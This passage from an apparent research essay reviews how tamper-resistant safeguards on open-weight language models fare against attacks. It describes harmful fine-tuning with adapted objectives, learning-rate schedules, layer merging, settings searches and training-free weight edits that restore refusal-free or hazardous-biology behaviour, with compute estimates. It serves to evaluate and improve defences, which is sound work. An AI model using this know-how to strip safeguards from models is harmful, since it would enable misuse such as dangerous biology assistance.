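Pretraining the same model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3, takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. The attack takes about a millionth of that. If a defence made the attack a hundred times slower, it would still take only about a ten-thousandth of the compute used for pretraining.

The usual threat model excludes attackers who have enough compute for a large part of pretraining. If we set the limit at 1% of pretraining compute, a defence would have to hold for about 4.6 million steps of this size to cover every attacker below it. An evaluation of 500 steps covers about the first 0.01% of that range.

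These attacks also take little time. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs. At that speed, the 500-step attack on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about two hours on one GPU. If the attack were a hundred times slower, it would take about nine days, which is inconvenient but feasible for almost anyone who can rent a GPU.

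The attacker might run out of data before running out of compute. The slowed attack would process 1.6 billion tokens, but the corpus of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks has only about 150 million. The attacker would have to go through it about eleven times, and a model normally learns less from repeated passes than from new text.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

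O'Brien and colleagues tested a different type of defence, which tries to prevent the model from learning hazardous knowledge at all. They removed documents about dual-use biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discards any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version passes the flagged documents to a small classifier, which keeps the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

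A filtered model has to learn the subject from the attacker's data, because fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never had. A better optimiser may speed up the learning, but it cannot add facts that are missing from the data. Rosati and colleagues ruled out slowing an attacker by increasing the distance between the starting weights and a good solution for the attacker's task, but pretrained weights may not be close to such a solution if the subject was missing from pretraining.

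The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best earlier defences they tested. Their attacks included two runs that updated all the weights and two that used LoRA. Adding harmless text to the attack data did not make the attacks stronger. They mainly compared the filtered models with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful inputs. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no biology data, undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

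They left TAR out of the comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train, and because earlier evaluations had found that it made models less fluent and resisted fine-tuning poorly.

Filtering had no visible effect on the models' other abilities in standard tests. But it has to happen before pretraining, so a developer cannot apply it to an existing model. The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and they do not know how well filtering works for larger models.

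Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, the resulting models did not reliably resist attacks better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts and can emerge from almost any training data.

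They also tried to teach the models false biology by having another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and adding the results to the last stage of training. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores. A likely explanation is that even false biology made the models better at guessing what a correct answer looks like.

### A much faster recovery

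Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strongly filtered model and got a very different result. At one learning rate, the model still scored 47.6% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, but at three times that rate it passed 60% after about 126 steps. O'Brien and colleagues had used a learning rate between these two for their 10,000-step attacks.

The two groups measured different things, so the apparent cut in resistance, by a factor of about 80, is not a like-for-like comparison. WMDP-Bio has a known weakness: always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version in which the model judges each option separately. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model started at 40.8%, which is lower than the score from always picking the longest answer.

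The 60% target is also odd for this model, because the same model trained without filtering reached only a little over 50% after 550 billion tokens. If 126 steps took the filtered model past 60%, it outscored a model that had been trained on the filtered-out material. The filtered model seems unlikely to have learned that much biology so quickly, and part of the gain probably came from learning how to answer this kind of question. O'Brien and colleagues suspected something similar when an attack on the model's activations raised its multiple-choice score but not its score on a version of the test without visible options.

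A run on the unfiltered twin would help settle this. If the twin also rose from 50% to 60% within a few dozen steps, test-taking skill would explain much of the recovery. Rosati and colleagues instead compare the filtered model with Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 60% in 10 steps at the higher rate. Llama-3.1-8B is much more capable, so filtering is not the only reason the filtered model took 126 steps rather than 10.

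The result still weakens the 10,000-step claim, because a modest change in the attack can produce a high score on the standard test. Only further tests could show how much real knowledge came back. Even so, filtering did better than TAR, against which the attack needed about 66 steps at both of these learning rates.

### The attacker's data

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone able to run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more at very little extra cost. They expect data to be the real obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. However, they say little is known about how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the harm that fine-tuning on it can do.

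The attacker may be able to put the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on the abstracts of research papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could still use biology supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering against an attacker who changes only the prompt.

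None of the defences, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. Resisting more fine-tuning steps in the closed-book test did not protect a model against this attack.

The danger from such an attack depends on what the model provides beyond the documents themselves. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. A capable model might still help by explaining the paper, combining it with others or turning it into a plan, and multiple-choice questions don't measure any of these.

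### Knowledge that the developer can delete

Filters miss some hazardous documents, and the model will learn something from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to make pretraining more tolerant of such errors by reserving part of the network for the hazardous subject. When a training example is labelled hazardous, they zero the gradients for the other parameters, so the example changes only the reserved part. They delete that part after training.

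This method was tested on small models, including by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, it gave a better balance than filtering between forgetting the subject and keeping everything else. The knowledge was also harder to restore than with RMU, a common unlearning method. An attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to bring the model back to its original performance on the subject.

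RMU is a weak baseline, however. In tests by Rosati and colleagues on an 8-billion-parameter model, it failed within about 40 steps at four of five learning rates. Seven times that would be fewer than 300 steps, but the two experiments differ too much for this to be a prediction.

### An attack with a developer's resources

Academic groups can rarely afford the attacks that a well-funded organisation could carry out. OpenAI attacked its own gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025, trying to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). For biology, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks related to creating threats, and let the models browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained them to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment.

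The study assumes that an attacker can remove the model's refusals and estimates how dangerous the model would then be. It does not test a tamper-resistant safeguard. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not substantially more capable. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

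The approach avoids some weaknesses of step counts. The attackers had expert data, ample compute and a search tool, so the study covers the combination of fine-tuning and retrieval that defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested. Its result is still a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, because the weights will remain available and someone may later find a better training method. The reassuring result also depends on the model's limited ability, so a developer could not count on it for a stronger model.

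## Evaluations in which the attacker adapts to the defence

OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss had ample data and compute, but no tamper-resistant safeguard to overcome. Designers of such safeguards usually publish how they work, so an attacker can look for weaknesses in the method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is final, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. The term is unrelated to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and using Adam because it is the default does not make an attack adaptive. An attacker who merges SpecDef's extra layers is adapting to the defence, even if they then use plain gradient descent.

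Adaptive evaluation took hold in research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways too slight for a person to notice, and normally finds the change by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient wrong, random or unusable, which stalled the usual attacks, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. With attacks designed for each obstacle, the team completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the other, within the threat models that the defenders had chosen. A stronger kind of attack, which one defence's designers had dismissed as "computationally impossible", cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

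Several tamper-resistant safeguards resemble those defences. They make the harmful gradient small, or allow only tiny steps along it, but an attacker who finds another route can still reach harmful weights. One of the seven defences is also similar to TAR. It combined an obscured gradient with training against simulated attacks. Its designers measured 80% accuracy under their own attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 30%. A classifier trained against strong attacks, with no obscured gradient, kept about 50%. Training against a weak attack had mainly taught the model to resist that attack.

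Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as an attack that does no better when it is allowed to change the image more. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the signs do not cover every case. They can expose a bad evaluation, but a defence that shows none of them may still be weak.

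### Changing the attacker's objective

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, applied this approach to harmful fine-tuning. They surveyed 15 defences, ten of them published since 2025, and sorted them into two groups. Twelve are designed to stall harmful training by making its gradient small, random or misleading. These include TAR, RepNoise (which pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise) and, despite its title, the method from *Self-Destructing Models*. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, let harmful training succeed but make it destroy the model's general ability. Neither SpecDef nor BECON is among the 15, though BECON's plateau would fit the stalling group.

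An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. Let L_h be the loss on harmful data and L_c the loss on ordinary tasks. The attack succeeds only if both end up low enough:

L_h(θ) ≤ τ_h and L_c(θ) ≤ τ_c

where τ_h and τ_c are thresholds. Stalling defences keep L_h high, while the self-destructing ones let L_h fall and push L_c up. Zloczower and colleagues argue that all 15 designs assume an attacker who trains only to lower L_h. No threat model for open weights imposes that restriction, so they gave their attacker an objective that reflects both conditions.

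Changing the attack's objective was expected to work because the defences act locally, with each one shaping the loss near the released weights or along the path of a simulated attack. A different objective changes the gradient, and so the path the attack takes, and none of the defences comes with a proof that harmful, capable weights are unreachable by other paths.

They attacked six of the defences. Vaccine, Booster, VAA and Unlearn-Smooth stall training, while CTRAP and SDD are self-destructing. They applied all but Unlearn-Smooth to each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Unlearn-Smooth they used the one model its designers had released, which made 16 defended models in all. They used the same attack on every model, without tuning it for individual defences, and an automated judge scored the answers to 18,189 harmful prompts.

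The attack restored harmful behaviour with little loss of general ability. The share of harmful answers rose in every case, by 0.20 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score on four tests of general ability changed by between −0.018 and +0.065, except for the Unlearn-Smooth model, whose score rose by 0.26, presumably because the defence had damaged the model.

Several of the defences also fail against ordinary attacks, so it is less clear how much of this the new objective contributed. For each defence, Zloczower and colleagues repeated the type of attack its designers had used to test it. The table shows how much the share of harmful answers rose under the ordinary attack, then under the new objective.

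| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.00 / 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| CTRAP | 0.03 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.32 | 0.08 / 0.38 |
| Booster | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
| VAA | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.44 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| SDD | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.79 / 0.69 |

The adaptive attack beat the ordinary one by at least 0.2 on six of the 16 models. The clearest case is Vaccine on Llama-2-7B, which resisted the ordinary attack completely but failed badly against the adaptive one. VAA, SDD and Unlearn-Smooth (0.68 and 0.74) had already largely failed against the ordinary attacks. The adaptive attack did worse on two models, although its results for VAA on Qwen3-8B varied widely between runs.

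The comparison also favours the adaptive attack because it used thousands of harmful examples, while some of the ordinary attacks used a hundred or fewer. Running the ordinary objective on the larger dataset would have separated the effect of the objective from the effect of the extra data, but the paper does not report this test for all six defences.

It does compare the two objectives more directly on one model, Qwen3-8B defended with Vaccine, with five passes through the data for each. The ordinary attack's harmful loss barely moved after the first pass, from 1.96 to 1.93, while the adaptive attack's ended at 1.74. These final losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of 14.5% (e^−1.93) after the ordinary attack and 17.6% (e^−1.74) after the adaptive one. The gain is modest and comes from a single pair of runs, but it suggests that the objective has some effect of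 its own.

Zloczower and colleagues' attack raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B defended with Booster by 0.20, only slightly more than the ordinary attack did. Their claim that the attack broke every defence they evaluated is therefore too strong for this case. Because they report the change in this share but not its final level, readers cannot tell how often the model still refuses.

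The adaptive attack took about 2.6 times as much compute as the ordinary one, but still only a median of 1.1 GPU-hours per run, compared with 0.43. Measuring the damage took far more compute than the attack, because generating and scoring a model's answers required about nine GPU-hours.

#### The learning-rate schedule

A second attack kept the ordinary harmful objective and changed only the learning-rate schedule. Zloczower and colleagues report results only for SDD. The attack defeated SDD on all three models, raising the share of harmful answers by 0.64 to 0.71, with an average loss of ability between 0.01 and 0.08.

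This part of the study is the closest to defences based on conditioning, because it concerns the size of the attacker's steps. SDD was a poor choice for the test because the ordinary attack had already raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 0.68 across the three models. With the new schedule, the average was 0.67. The experiment confirms that SDD is weak but gives no evidence that the schedule helped.

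The same idea might work better against a plateau like BECON's, where an attacker needs to move away from the released weights. It seems less promising against SpecDef, where the attacker would have to change the architecture first.

#### Defences that nobody attacked in this study

Zloczower and colleagues extend their conclusion well beyond the six defences, writing that one family of attacks covers Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR, CTRAP and SEAM. Of these five, they report attacks only on Vaccine and CTRAP.

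The argument for including TAR is reasonable, because TAR simulates attackers with a fixed type of objective, and a different objective could lead the model along a path that TAR never trained against. However, TAR simulates many steps of fine-tuning, which none of the six attacked defences does, so it may protect against more attacks. The main evidence against TAR and RepNoise comes from other work, including a 2024 evaluation by Qi, Wei and colleagues that changed details of the fine-tuning set-up.

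Zloczower and colleagues also conjecture that an adaptive attacker can always unlock a harmful capability if the defence only blocks access to it. They think a durable defence may have to remove the capability itself, but that current ways of removing it reduce a model's usefulness too much. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are a partial exception, at least at a modest scale.

### Searching for the strongest settings

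An attacker who has no insight into a defence can still try many settings and keep the best result. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If each attack run independently has a 5% chance of defeating a defence, fourteen runs give the attacker a better than even chance of success. An attacker with 50 GPU-hours to use on one-hour runs would probably defeat the defence, although a paper that reports one typical attack would describe it as 95% effective.

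The calculation also limits what a tester can conclude from failed attacks. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. But real attempts are rarely independent. They may all fail for the same reason, in which case another 50 of the same type would add little evidence. Or a search program may learn from early results and succeed sooner than independent attempts would.

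*TamperBench* includes a search over attack settings as part of the test. It covers 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and nine types of tampering. Two are harmless fine-tuning, six are harmful fine-tuning, and one alters the model's internal representations while it runs. For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, for a total of 6,720 runs. The attack on internal representations used fixed settings because each run took too much compute.

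The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. From each search, the benchmark keeps the most harmful result among runs that lost no more than 10% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search can select useless models. For example, the full fine-tuning run with the highest harm score lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

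For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. The most effective type was usually jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular style of prompt. One version of it was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

Of the five published defences, only TAR lowered the worst-case score noticeably, by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But TAR's MMLU-Pro score before any attack was 18%, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR still reached only 24% when a language model graded the answers.

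The scoring method also affects how good TAR looks. When a second judge's scores were averaged over the malicious attacks, TAR scored 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76. A developer who published only those averages could claim to have nearly halved the harm, even though the strongest attack still worked.

CRL, another of the five, helped against accidental harm but not against deliberate attacks. After harmless fine-tuning, its average harm score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85.

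*TamperBench* also tested seven defences that its team re-implemented, applying each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some of these results may reflect the re-implementations rather than the defences themselves. The team found no evidence that its version of one defence, RSN-Tune, worked even against the harmless fine-tuning it was designed for, though the original code also gave null results.

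Tuning the defender's settings helped against a weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and data that were only 2% harmful. Under this attack, tuning reduced Booster's harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned defence still had a harm score of 0.82 or higher, so testing only the weaker attack would have made Booster look successful.

*TamperBench* provides little evidence on how the attacker's choice of optimiser affects robustness. Its main searches always use AdamW. An appendix adds SGD and AdaFactor, an optimiser that uses less memory than Adam, and finds that neither produces stronger attacks, although a larger harmful dataset does. That test used an undefended model, on which AdamW already works well, so it cannot show whether another optimiser would help against a defence designed to slow AdamW down. It also included no curvature-aware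 method.

A search over settings is also a limited form of adaptation. The program adjusts numerical settings in response to results, but it would never produce attacks such as merging two layers or solving the last layer exactly, which come from knowing how the defence works.

### Tampering without training

Some attacks on open weights involve no fine-tuning. The attacker may edit the weights directly or control the text that the model continues. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two such methods on models defended with TAR and SEAM. The attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

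TAR generally held up better than SEAM. On one set of prompts, direct editing succeeded on 26% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter TAR model and 73% of requests to its SEAM counterpart. The size of TAR's advantage on another set is uncertain because the paper reports success rates of both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on TAR.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. Against SEAM, one randomly chosen variant succeeded on 4% of requests, 20 variants on 39% and all 96 on 73%, about 18 times the rate for one. If the attempts had been independent, 20 variants would have succeeded on 56% of requests and all 96 on 98%, so some requests evidently resist most variants. An attacker does not have to repeat the search for each request. When the researchers chose one variant by its results on separate prompts, it succeeded on 58%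 of requests.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in three other open-weight models. One had a self-destructing safeguard, and another had gone through pretraining designed for safety.

Comparing optimisers would not reveal these failures, because the attacker never takes a training step and so the curvature of the loss is irrelevant. SpecDef is an extreme case because it leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a prompt-only attack should succeed exactly as often with it as without it. However, the results concern refusals, and this type of attack cannot supply knowledge that the model never learned.

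### What developers report before release

Most of this evidence comes from research prototypes. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language and multimodal models released between January and October 2025, and six image and video generators. None mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only the report for gpt-oss described tests in which the developer tampered with the model before release. Six of the ten language-model reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two.

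Casper and colleagues, whose survey is now a year old, suggest that developers may be neglecting these methods, using them without documenting it, or waiting for versions that work. Whichever is true, outsiders have had almost no deployed safeguard to test and no developer's claim of tamper resistance to check.

Claims of tamper resistance have not held up well under outside testing. Papers on new defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues knew of no defence that a separate team had confirmed could resist more than several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. They also note that some major developers hinder good-faith safety research with legal terms or technical obstacles.

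### What a convincing test would vary and disclose

Athalye and colleagues think it is meaningless to limit an attacker's compute artificially. They write that a classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. Tamper-resistant safeguards need a different standard, because they are meant to increase the resources an attack requires. But the objection still applies to any compute limit based on the tester's resources instead of the attacker's.

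A useful claim would therefore state the attacker's compute budget, the attacker's access and the result. For example, a developer might claim that no attacker with full access to the weights and 1,000 GPU-hours, including failed runs, raised the model above 40% on WMDP-Bio while keeping 90% of its general ability. Another team could disprove such a claim with a single successful attack.

To test such a claim for a defence that relies on conditioning, the attackers would have to be free to vary several things:

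- the optimiser, including curvature-aware methods, with a separate search for each one's learning rate and schedule
- the architecture, by merging, splitting or rescaling layers before training
- the parameters they train, from the whole network down to a last layer that they can solve exactly
- the objective and the data, including data that the defender never saw
- the type of attack, including tampering that needs no training.

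Trying every combination of attack settings would take too much compute, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which settings are necessary. Knowing how the defence works can help a tester choose what to try first. For SpecDef, it is better to merge the layers before trying the Sophia or Muon optimisers, while for BECON it is better to start by changing the optimiser and the objective.

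Published results should include the number of attempts, the total compute used, the number of diverged runs, and both the strongest and average attack results. The undefended model should go through the same search with the same data. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the defence slowed the attack or the attacker chose poor settings. Zloczower and colleagues' study shows how easily a missing control can make two explanations hard to separate.

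A search also tends to select lucky runs, so testers should repeat the winning attack with new random seeds and fresh questions. *TamperBench* measures general ability on 560 questions, so the score of a model that gets 45% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The permitted loss for that model is only 4.5 points, so an attack could pass the filter partly by chance.

Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to the held-out data on which researchers test a finished model. If the designers patch the defence after seeing the attack, they need a new attack aimed at the patched version to test it. TAR's designers added a type of attack to its training, so its later success against that type does not count as a fresh test.

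Other teams can test a defence against adaptive attacks only if they have the defended model. Only four of the defences that Athalye and colleagues studied came with complete source code. Zloczower and colleagues could attack Unlearn-Smooth because its designers had published a defended model, but they had to build the other five defences themselves. A rebuilt defence may be weaker than the original.
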